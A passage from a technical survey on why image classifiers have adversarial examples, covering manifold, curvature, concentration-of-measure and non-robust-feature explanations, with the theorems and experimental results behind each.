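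*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) uses the principal components of the training data, which are the directions of greatest variance in descending order, instead of an autoencoder. It reports that the top components contribute very little to adversarial perturbations and that the middle ones individually contribute most. This fits the idea that networks are fragile where the data vary little, but it is not evidence for or against dimples. Shamir and colleagues leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks, and only hope that the common shape of the image manifold will explain it.

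### Adversarial examples along the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial vulnerability comes only from leaving the data manifold, in which case a good classifier would be safe on it. They used images whose manifold they knew exactly, made by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. An ordinary attack left the manifold almost at a right angle, and the closest point on the manifold to the altered image was nearly always the original image.

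They then searched for errors on the manifold by changing the settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation, instead of its pixels. The letter and font stayed the same, so the true label did too. These on-manifold adversarial examples existed but were considerably harder to find. For handwritten characters, they had to approximate the manifold with a generative model, and the adversarial examples looked like natural variations, such as an 8 without its tail.

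Stutz and colleagues regard adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold as ordinary generalisation errors, like any other test images the network gets wrong. Training on these examples improved accuracy on clean images. More training data also improved accuracy, but it did not change the networks' robustness to regular attacks. This suggests that the networks have two separate weaknesses, and that the off-manifold account explains only one of them.

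Xiao and colleagues found the division less clear on photographs. They restricted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with 92.14% clean accuracy to chosen principal components of the image's class. Accuracy fell to 12% under attacks in the top 500 directions, 22% under attacks in the bottom 500, and 5.27% under unrestricted attacks. They conclude that on-manifold attacks are more powerful than off-manifold ones. But 216 directions account for 95% of the dataset's variance, so the top 500 also include many of the middle directions.

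They also attacked by changing the inputs of a generative model, which produces only natural-looking images if it works well. An adversarially trained network kept 50.18% accuracy under ordinary PGD but only 8.51% under this attack. The comparison is uneven because this attack did not limit how far the pixels could change, but it shows that robustness to small pixel changes does not necessarily extend to larger, natural-looking ones.

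The evidence still supports the off-manifold account's claim that directions with almost no variance are sufficient for an attack, since perturbing only the bottom 500 lowered the network's accuracy by 70 points. The account also explains how a network can be both accurate and fragile. *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* provides some further support, reporting that aligning gradients with selected principal variations of the data improves robustness to gradient-based attacks. However, the evidence does not support the claim that every adversarial example lies off the manifold. For photographs, being "on" or "off" the manifold is better treated as a matter of degree, and *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) defines the terms by how much the features vary.

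### Curvature and universal perturbations

In the explanations so far, the decision boundary near an image is roughly flat. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and others measured its shape in 2018 and found that it was flat in most directions and curved in a few. The networks were most vulnerable in the curved directions. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the group also found that decision regions are connected but not convex, and that the boundary's curvature helps to distinguish adversarial images from natural ones. Connected regions are hard to reconcile with the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had imagined.

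The boundaries near different images also resemble one another. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others showed in 2016 that a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern added to every image, can fool a network on most of them. No single pattern could do this if the nearest boundary lay in a different direction from each image. The theorem of Melamed and colleagues predicts something similar. Their perturbation always lies along one line, fixed by the leftover weights, and only its length and sign depend on the input. In their two-class setting, the two classes need opposite signs to flip the network's prediction.

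### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) studied the whole region that a network assigns to a class instead of the boundary near particular images. They defined the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which it gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample this set, they started from uniform random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in the direction that raised the log-probability of the class fastest, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the probability passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times and estimated the dimension of the resulting cloud of images in two ways.

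The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. The two-nearest-neighbour method compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. On a surface of dimension d, the probability that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is 2^(−d), which is a quarter for d = 2 and about one in a million for d = 20. In high dimensions, the method needs impossibly many samples and gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

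For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For natural photographs of a single class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20, respectively. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a prompt of random letters gave about the same value as "a photo of a bedroom".

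Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of the space that every image is close to it. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid of dimension d, placed at random among images with D pixel values. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, since two random values between 0 and 1 that represent the image and the ellipsoid's centre differ by 1/6 in mean square. The second covers whatever distance remains once the ellipsoid's own size is taken off. For D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of 7, four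 times the longest perturbation that the usual budget of 8/255 allows, so the model illustrates a trend but does not account for actual attacks.

They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, although nobody had trained them for that, and their manifolds were further from random starting images. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet. Even the most robust networks had manifolds with a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. One network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its ratio was lowest, at 80 to 140. Nearly all other samples looked like noise.

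### Does high dimension cause vulnerability or restate it?

By the usual mathematical definition, every perceptual manifold has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a network that gives an image a probability of 0.95 also gives more than 0.9 to every image close enough to it. The same is true of people, who still see a cat in a photograph with faint noise added. So the comparison is between everything the network accepts and actual photographs, which are a small sample of what people accept.

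The ellipsoid formula also shows that a region needs large radii to be close, even if it spans every dimension. A full-dimensional ball with a radius of 1 would have an expected squared distance of about 467, almost as large as that of a 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

The measured dimension also depends on where the sampling starts. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/1,000,000). For CIFAR-10 this is 3,063, almost the same as the value for the standard network. For ImageNet it is about 130,800, and Salvatore and colleagues report just over 130,000 for a standard network. The likely reason is that gradient ascent barely has to change the noise before a standard network classifies it as a cat with high confidence, so the samples keep the dimension of the noise. If so, the high dimension is largely another measure of the same vulnerability, starting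 from noise instead of photographs. A robust network requires larger changes, which remove more of the initial randomness, so we should expect some correlation between robustness and dimension whatever causes the vulnerability.

The recognisable horses and deer are harder to dismiss because the sampling procedure does not favour natural images. Showing that dimension is a cause would require lowering it without adversarial training and finding that robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues recommend lowering it but did not run that experiment.

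## Concentration of measure and the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable

In 2018 and 2019, several groups proved that, under certain assumptions about the data, every classifier has adversarial examples, whatever its architecture or training. The proofs rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set of substantial probability. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but researchers disagree about whether photographs are spread out in the way the theorems assume.

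### Isoperimetry on a sphere

If you paint one hemisphere of a sphere of radius 1 and then everything within a distance of 0.05 of it, the second step raises the painted share from 50% to 52.5% in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, it raises the share to more than 98%, because almost the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator. A point's height above the equator is one of 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so it is typically about 1/√3072 ≈ 0.018.

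The hemisphere is the worst case. By the isoperimetric inequality on the sphere, any other set that covers half the surface, however scattered, grows at least as fast when we add its surroundings. Mathematicians describe this growth with the concentration function,

α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ ½,

where μ is probability and A_ε contains every point within ε of A. In words, α(ε) is the largest share of the space that can lie further than ε from a set of probability one half. On the unit sphere in d dimensions it is at most √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2). Isoperimetry is also a premise of the law of robustness, which a later section covers.

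### Classifiers that make a few errors

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial problem with two classes, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. They proved that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

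Φ⁻¹(p)/√d,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. The errors are furthest away when they all sit in one cap around a pole, but in high dimensions even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. For d = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2.33/√500 ≈ 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart. Doubling the distance would require cutting the error rate from 1% to about two in a million.

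They then trained a network on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million test points, but PGD restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. These errors lie exactly on the data manifold, so the off-manifold explanations in the previous section do not apply to them.

A simpler network with quadratic units shows how a network can be so accurate and yet so fragile. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients, and the network makes no errors if all of them lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, most of the coefficients were outside this range. On a random point the errors in the coefficients average out, but an attacker can move the point towards the axes whose coefficients are most wrong. With unlimited training data, every coefficient ended up inside the range and the network had no adversarial examples.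 The geometry therefore does not make errors inevitable, although it does link the error rate to the distance to the nearest error.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument to every concentrated space. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a region E of probability 1%, and b is a distance at which α(b) is below 1%.

1. Assume that less than half of the space lies within b of E. The rest then has a probability of more than one half, so all but a share α(b) of the space lies within b of the rest.
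2. The points of E do not lie within b of the rest, so E has a probability of at most α(b), which is less than 1%. This contradicts the starting point.
3. So at least half of the space lies within b of E. Moving out by another b reaches all but a share α(b) of the space.

More than 99% of inputs are therefore within 2b of an error. If the inputs are strings of 10,000 independent random bits, flipping about 300 of them is enough to reach one. The argument requires more than a single misclassified point, but in many spaces it works if the region E has probability of at least one over a polynomial in the dimension. The theorem proves only that the errors exist. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) gives polynomial-time attacks that find them when the parts of the input are independent.

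Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, derived a similar bound from a condition on each class, known as a transportation-cost inequality. Gaussian classes satisfy it, as do uniform distributions on spheres. If σ is the noise level of the class and err is the classifier's error rate on it, robust accuracy collapses once the budget exceeds

σ · √(2 ln(1/err)).

For an error rate of 1% the threshold is 3.0σ, and at twice that budget robust accuracy is at most 1%. For the ℓ∞ norm the threshold shrinks by a factor of √d, to 0.055σ per coordinate when d = 3,072. The result of Gilmer and colleagues follows as a special case. For a stretched Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. Photographs vary far more in a few directions than in the rest, so even if they were Gaussian, σ would be large and the guarantee weak. Dohmatob found that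 the robust accuracy of an MNIST network dropped suddenly beyond a certain budget, as the theorem predicts. This is only suggestive, because any network whose images lie at similar distances from the boundary would show the same drop. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also notes that MNIST might not satisfy the theorem's condition.

### Errors in noisy images

There is one distribution whose shape researchers know exactly, because they create it themselves by adding Gaussian noise to a photograph. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used it to apply the theory to real networks. If the decision boundary is flat and noise of standard deviation σ per coordinate causes errors at a rate μ, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

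−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this gives a distance of 0.23. The noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer than a typical noisy image. Real decision boundaries are not flat, but most test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lay close to the predicted relationship. In one case, noise with a typical length of 31 caused a panda to be classified as a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest image classified as a poodle is 0.25 away, and PGD found one at 0.19.

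For boundaries of any shape, isoperimetry also implies that the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). Five networks already came close to this limit. At σ = 0.1, a network would have to misclassify fewer than three in ten million noisy images for most of them to withstand ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5, the usual budget.

This makes adversarial examples less mysterious, since a network that errs on 1% of noisy images must have errors close to most of those images. But the geometry doesn't determine how often a network errs in noise, so that rate still needs explaining. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers it, so the data don't determine it either.

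### Theorems that also cover perfect classifiers

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, use the prediction-change definition, so their theorem needs no errors to start from. They assume that a generator produces every image from a list of k independent normal random numbers, and that moving a distance t in the space of these lists changes the image by at most Lt. If no class has more than half of the images, a perturbation of length at most η changes the prediction for a share of the images of at least

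1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

For η = 2L this is 83%. If we scale the images so that their typical length is about √k, the perturbation is about 2L/√k of an image's length, which is small when the generator is smooth and k is large.

The assumption also yields a theorem about transfer. If two classifiers disagree on a share δ of the images, a single perturbation fools both on at least the share of images that the bound guarantees for one, minus 2δ. Few other explanations predict transfer between arbitrary accurate classifiers. Another theorem concerns the off-manifold attacks of the previous section. If a classifier first replaces each input with the nearest image the generator can produce, it is at least half as robust to arbitrary perturbations as it is to perturbations that stay among the generator's images. The large gap between these two kinds of robustness in ordinary networks is therefore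 avoidable in principle.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dispense with the generator. Since pixel values run from 0 to 1, images lie in a cube with sides of length 1. Let U be the highest value that the probability density of a class reaches. If a classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

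1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The published theorem has a misprint in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. For U = 1 and ε = 1, the subtracted term is 0.043/6.28 ≈ 0.007, so the probability exceeds 99%. A change of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 coordinates alters each by about 4.6/255. A class whose density is at most 1 must be uniform over the whole cube, so its images look like static. If ten classes of equal size divide the cube between them, each has U = 10, and the bound is still 93%.

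The theorem's conclusion is strong partly because it uses the corrupted-instance definition. When the classes fill the cube, most points are close to a point whose true class is different, so even a perfect classifier has adversarial examples under this definition.

The choice of norm matters too. Suppose a classifier only checks whether the first pixel value is above one half. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change its answer on about 6% of uniformly random images. A theorem that covers all classifiers on the cube therefore can't guarantee adversarial examples for more than about 6% of such images at that budget, at least with two classes of equal size.

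Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the cube theorem to targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. If the classifier assigns at least a fraction V of the cube to that class, an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) is enough, which is 0.86 when V is a tenth. In their experiments on photographs and generated images, targeted attacks required on average two to four times the mean squared change of untargeted attacks, where any wrong class counts as success.

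### What happens when the density peak is high

The cube theorem depends on U staying moderate. A class that occupies a share v of the cube's volume must have a density of at least 1/v somewhere, and in high dimensions v can be tiny even for a class that looks spread out. For example, if the images of a class fill a box with sides of 0.9 instead of 1, the box's volume is 0.9^3072 ≈ e^(−324), so U is about e^324. The bound then stays below zero until πε² reaches about 320, which means an ε of about 10. This is almost six times the length of the longest perturbation allowed by the 8/255 limit. In general, if U grows like e^(λd), the bound is uninformative unless the attacker may change each coordinate by about √(λ/π) on average, and this amount does not shrink with dimension.

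Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robustness is possible only if classes are localised in this way. They call this "concentrated", a word that means nearly the opposite in the rest of this literature. If some classifier is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of length ε on all but a share δ of the data, then at least one class has all but a share δ of its probability in a set of volume at most C·e^(−dε), where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to that class. This is because the robust images of a class must lie deeper than ε inside its region, and removing a thin outer layer from a high-dimensional region removes nearly all of its volume. Shrinking the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves 0.99^3072 of the volume, about 4 parts in 10¹⁴.

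Two localised classes might still occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Each class must have a set that holds all but a fraction δ of its probability, and at most a fraction γ of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier that correctly labels each set and its surroundings then has a robust error of at most δ + γ.

Their example uses the same kind of sphere on which other theorems make adversarial examples inevitable. One class lies around a pole, at a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density at the pole is infinite, so the inevitability bound is vacuous. A flat cut between the classes is robust. For ε = 0.01, it protects 90% of the polar class and practically all of the other class, most of which lies near the equator. The result shows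 that robust classifiers exist for such data, but in general it gives no way to find them. The section on accuracy discusses whether the classes in real image datasets are far enough apart.

### Testing the premises on images

One test is to look for a set of possible errors that lies as far as possible from typical images. If a distant set exists, the shape of the data cannot explain why errors are close. Gilmer and colleagues ran this test on MNIST. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.3. They then cut the space with a plane across the direction of greatest variance, so that 1% of images lay beyond it. The average distance to this region was 6.59, about five times as far. No trained model makes exactly those errors, but the region shows that a 1% error rate alone does not force errors to be closer than that.

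Fawzi and colleagues compared their bound with the measured robustness of networks, using a generator trained on CIFAR-10. The bound guarantees that for a quarter of the images, a perturbation of at most 10% of the image's length will succeed. In practice, 0.02% was enough against a standard network and 0.2% against an adversarially trained one. The bound may be loose, and the generator only approximates real photographs, but a bound 500 times larger than the perturbation that worked against the standard network does little to explain that network's vulnerability.

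Mahloujifar and others (2019) and Prescott and others (2021) estimated the concentration of MNIST and CIFAR-10 from samples. Their images were at most 32 pixels wide, so their work could not show what happens to the same kind of picture at higher resolutions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied this in June 2026 using three datasets: vegetable seeds, 30 kinds of food, and AI-generated pictures labelled by the generator that made them. They shrank large originals to several sizes and drew the tightest box around each class, with its sides along the principal components. If the box has volume e^(−λd), λ measures how localised the class is.

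For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, and it also rose for the other two datasets. The cube theorem would apply only to attackers who may change each pixel by about half of the intensity range when λ = 0.80, and by 96% of the range when λ = 2.91. Actual attacks needed around 1% or less. The estimates are rough, since the group had to create at least 30,000 altered copies per class to compute a volume, but the gap is so wide that better estimates are unlikely to close it.

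### Why higher resolution still makes attacks easier

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that networks were easier to fool at higher image resolutions, whereas they should be harder to fool if localisation were all that mattered. They trained 64 networks on each dataset, combining four architectures, four training or defence methods and four resolutions. As the resolution rose from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, the mean squared change that fooled the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of images fell about sixfold for food images and more than twentyfold for generated ones. They leave open whether the cause lies in geometry, the data or the networks.

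An earlier thought experiment suggests that the vulnerability comes from the networks. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical ones. They proved that the best achievable robustness, measured as ℓ2 length, grows by exactly a factor of b, so the tolerable change per pixel stays the same. Adversarially trained networks roughly followed this rule, while ordinary networks became much easier to fool. Dimension also did not explain differences between datasets. CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, was far more vulnerable than MNIST enlarged to 3,136, which they attribute to CIFAR-10's more varied images.

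A similar argument applies to photographs. A network for 256 × 256 images could begin by averaging each 4 × 4 block and then classify the resulting 64 × 64 image. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need at least as large a change per pixel as against the smaller network. Clean accuracy would fall somewhat, because averaging removes detail. The most robust food classifier tolerated a mean squared change of 0.000316 at 64 × 64 but only 0.0000865 at 256 × 256, so the larger network was less robust than it could have been.

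The theorems are therefore sound, but their premises do not fit natural images, so the effect of resolution must have a different cause. The random initial weights discussed earlier are one candidate. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predict that the tolerable change per pixel shrinks like 1/√d, which would keep the ℓ2 length of the whole change constant. For the small MobileNet, an undefended food classifier, this length went from 0.39 at 64 × 64 to 0.46 at 400 × 400, close to the prediction. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, it rose from 2.0 to 5.2, so adversarial training can undo part of the effect. Isoperimetry may still play a role through the weights rather than the images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies it to networks with random weights.

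## Predictive features that small changes can flip, and features that share neurons

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial perturbations contain patterns people can't see but that do predict, in natural images, the class the network wrongly chooses. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so networks learn any pattern that helps, even if a small change to the image can flip it. In most of the explanations so far, a perturbation need not have anything to do with the class it imitates, because it succeeds through steep slopes, misplaced boundaries or the geometry of the input space.

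### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three kinds:

- A *useful* feature is correlated with the label, so E[y·f(x)] is positive.
- A *robustly useful* feature stays correlated with the label under attack, so E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] is positive.
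- A *useful, non-robust* feature is correlated with the label on natural data, but an attacker can remove or reverse the correlation.

Suppose inputs have two coordinates and come from two equally likely classes, +1 and −1. The first coordinate averages 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are equally informative. When each is divided by its standard deviation across the two classes combined, its average product with the label is 0.71. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can lower this average to 0.35 for the first coordinate and to −2.83 for the second, so only the first is robustly useful.

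The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its average divided by its variance, which gives the score x₁ + 10x₂. This classifier is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for one that uses x₁ alone. But a typical member of class +1, at (1, 0.1), changes class when its second coordinate falls just below −0.1. If the classifier used only x₁, the attacker would have to move this point by 1 instead of 0.2. The second coordinate is a direction of low variance, as in the off-manifold explanations, but here it carries information about the label.

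Ilyas and colleagues worked out what adversarial training does to such a problem when both classes are Gaussian. In a slightly relaxed version, it replaces each variance σ² with

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. For λ = 10, the variances of 1 and 0.01 become 1.19 and 0.137. The weight of the second coordinate drops from 10 to 0.73, while that of the first drops only from 1 to 0.84. The distance from the typical point to the boundary rises to 0.82, and accuracy falls to 86%. A theorem by Tsipras and others about this kind of trade-off appears in the section on accuracy.

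The definition also covers some unintended features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) looked for linear examples in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. No single principal component was both useful and fragile, but two kinds of combination were. One combines many weak, fragile components. The other mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing. This mixture is still correlated with the label, and an attacker can flip it by changing the useless part. This loophole also matters for superposition.

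### A training set without the fragile patterns

If vulnerability comes from fragile patterns in the data, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust network. Nobody can list these patterns, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. Take a training image x and record the activations of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers from which it computes its class scores.
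2. Pick another training image at random.
3. Change the pixels of this second image by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activations as x.
4. Store the result with the label of x.

The new image contains what the robust network responds to in x. The rest comes from an unrelated image, so it doesn't help predict the label. As a control, they built a second set the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set without adversarial examples and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

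| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Accuracy under PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, "robustified" images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images do not simply encode the filter's weights.

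The robustness is real but modest. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracy of 18.93% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The robustness also depended on the usual random flips and crops during training. In a separate comparison, the ℓ2 figure was 19.49% with them and 8.24% without.

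Even so, the result rules out explanations in which the architecture or training algorithm causes vulnerability regardless of the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the same architecture and training algorithm produced a fragile network on one dataset and a partly robust one on another.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from fragile patterns alone. They chose a target label for each training image, used PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to make an ordinary network assign that label, and stored the altered image under it. The targets were random in one version of the dataset, while in the other each target was the next class in the list, so all the dogs were labeled "frog" and all the frogs "horse".

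To a person, nearly every image in such a set looks unaltered and mislabelled. Yet networks trained only on these images could classify clean ones. On the correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test set, networks trained with random targets reached 63.3% accuracy and those trained with shifted targets reached 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet photographs grouped into nine classes, such as dog, bird and crab, the accuracies were 87.9% and 64.4%.

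The shifted version is the more demanding test because its labels consistently contradict what the images show. Every image that looks like a dog, for example, is labeled a frog. A network that learned from the visible patterns would get nearly every clean image wrong and give the shifted label instead. The trained network gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of test images and the correct label on 43.7%. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct labels and 65.5% shifted labels. Small changes cannot alter that network's answers much, so the perturbations added few patterns that could outweigh the visible ones.

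This is hard to explain if perturbations exploit only accidents of a single network, such as a boundary tilted by overfitting. A new network trained on the altered images would learn those accidents, which would not help it classify clean images. Engstrom and colleagues add that they did not mean to claim that all adversarial examples arise from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause.

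### Do robust features leak into the relabelled images?

The experiment could also work in a less interesting way, if the attack leaks information about the labels through robust features. Engstrom and colleagues describe a robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attacker can shift by at most 0.1. If labels are random, the feature starts out uncorrelated with them. The attack then shifts it by 0.1 towards the assigned label, which creates a weak correlation that a network can learn. If instead all cats are labelled "dog" and all dogs "cat", the attack lowers a cat's value only from 1 to 0.9. A network that learned from this feature would classify ordinary cats as dogs, so this kind of leakage can't help.

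In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh measured this effect using the ten class scores of a robust linear classifier as features, whose robustness he could verify exactly. A second linear classifier, trained on the relabelled images with only these features, reached 23.5% accuracy on clean test images when the targets were random, and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when they were shifted. Robust features therefore account for part of the 63.3% accuracy with random targets, and perhaps for more than Goh found, since a linear model can detect only some of them. The 43.7% accuracy with shifted targets is much firmer evidence, because the robust features Goh tested did not help there.

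*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations also contain features that people can recognise, and suggests that this partly explains the relabelling result. If so, some of what networks learn from perturbations is meaningful to humans.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations

The relabelling result seems less strange in the case of a linear classifier with two classes. Let w be its weight vector, scaled to length 1. Perturbing an image x towards a random label t, which is +1 or −1, gives x + 0.5·t·w. If a second linear classifier starts with weights of zero, gradient descent first moves them in the direction of the average of

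t·(x + 0.5·t·w) = t·x + 0.5·w.

The random signs make the first term nearly cancel when averaged. For 50,000 images of length 30, roughly the length of CIFAR-10 images, the average has a length of about 30/√50,000 ≈ 0.13, while the second term always has a length of 0.5. The new weights therefore point mostly along w, so the second classifier is about as accurate as the first.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer whose training images are all at right angles to each other. It also showed that even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes to learn from. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano et al., 2024) dropped the condition on the images. It proved that, for any data distribution, a wide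 network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean, correctly labelled images. The theory covers two classes, a fixed last layer and gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

These theorems support the claim that perturbations contain class information. But because they hold for any data distribution, the success of relabelled training can't by itself prove that photographs contain a special kind of hidden pattern. The perturbations reflect whatever the first network learned. One commentator in the 2019 discussion made a similar point by calling the experiment a form of distillation, in which one network copies another. Engstrom and colleagues accepted the description but replied that copying features produces an accurate network only if the features generalise to clean images.

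### Transfer between networks and between kinds of training

If fragile patterns are properties of the data, networks trained on similar data should learn many of the same ones, so an attack on one network should often work on another. This would explain why Szegedy and colleagues could fool a network with perturbations made for another network trained on none of the same images.

Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five architectures. They trained each on the shifted-label images, which they had made with a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on clean images. They also trained each normally and measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled it. Architectures that learned more from the perturbations were also easier to fool by transfer. Five architectures are a small sample, but a result from Nakkiran (2019), *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, fits the pattern.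 Nakkiran designed adversarial examples not to transfer, and new networks learned almost nothing from them.

Li and colleagues asked whether fragile patterns are useful beyond supervised learning, in which a network trains on labels. They used images like those in the control set of the first experiment, which carry the features of an ordinary network. On these they trained networks by three methods that need no labels:

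- In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar representations to differently cropped or recoloured copies of an image.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in missing patches.
- In diffusion modelling, it removes noise.

They then added a linear classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio was 0.645 for supervised learning but 0.074 for contrastive learning. On the robustified images, the two ratios were 0.880 and 0.775. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods had a ratio of 0.307 on the non-robust images and 0.791 on the robustified ones.

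The failure also occurs in the other direction. Using fragile patterns extracted from a contrastive network, another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised one reached only 18.7%. Adversarial examples transferred well among three supervised architectures but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

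The comparison of usefulness is somewhat unfair to methods that train without labels. The non-robust images differ from their randomly chosen starting images by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 length, so nearly everything visible in them is unrelated to the label. Nothing in training without labels favours a faint pattern over the visible content, even if that pattern predicts the label very well. The transfer results, which are harder to dismiss, show that the data alone do not determine which fragile patterns a network learns, and that the training objective matters more than the architecture.

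### Superposition

The account of Ilyas and colleagues concerns patterns in the data and doesn't explain how a network represents them. A newer account starts from the representation and comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a network compute. Researchers in this field often assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction, so the layer's activations are a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

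A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. It can represent more features if their directions overlap, which works as long as few of them are present at a time. This is superposition. The price is interference: if feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, the layer's reading for feature j is

aⱼ + the sum over all other features of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

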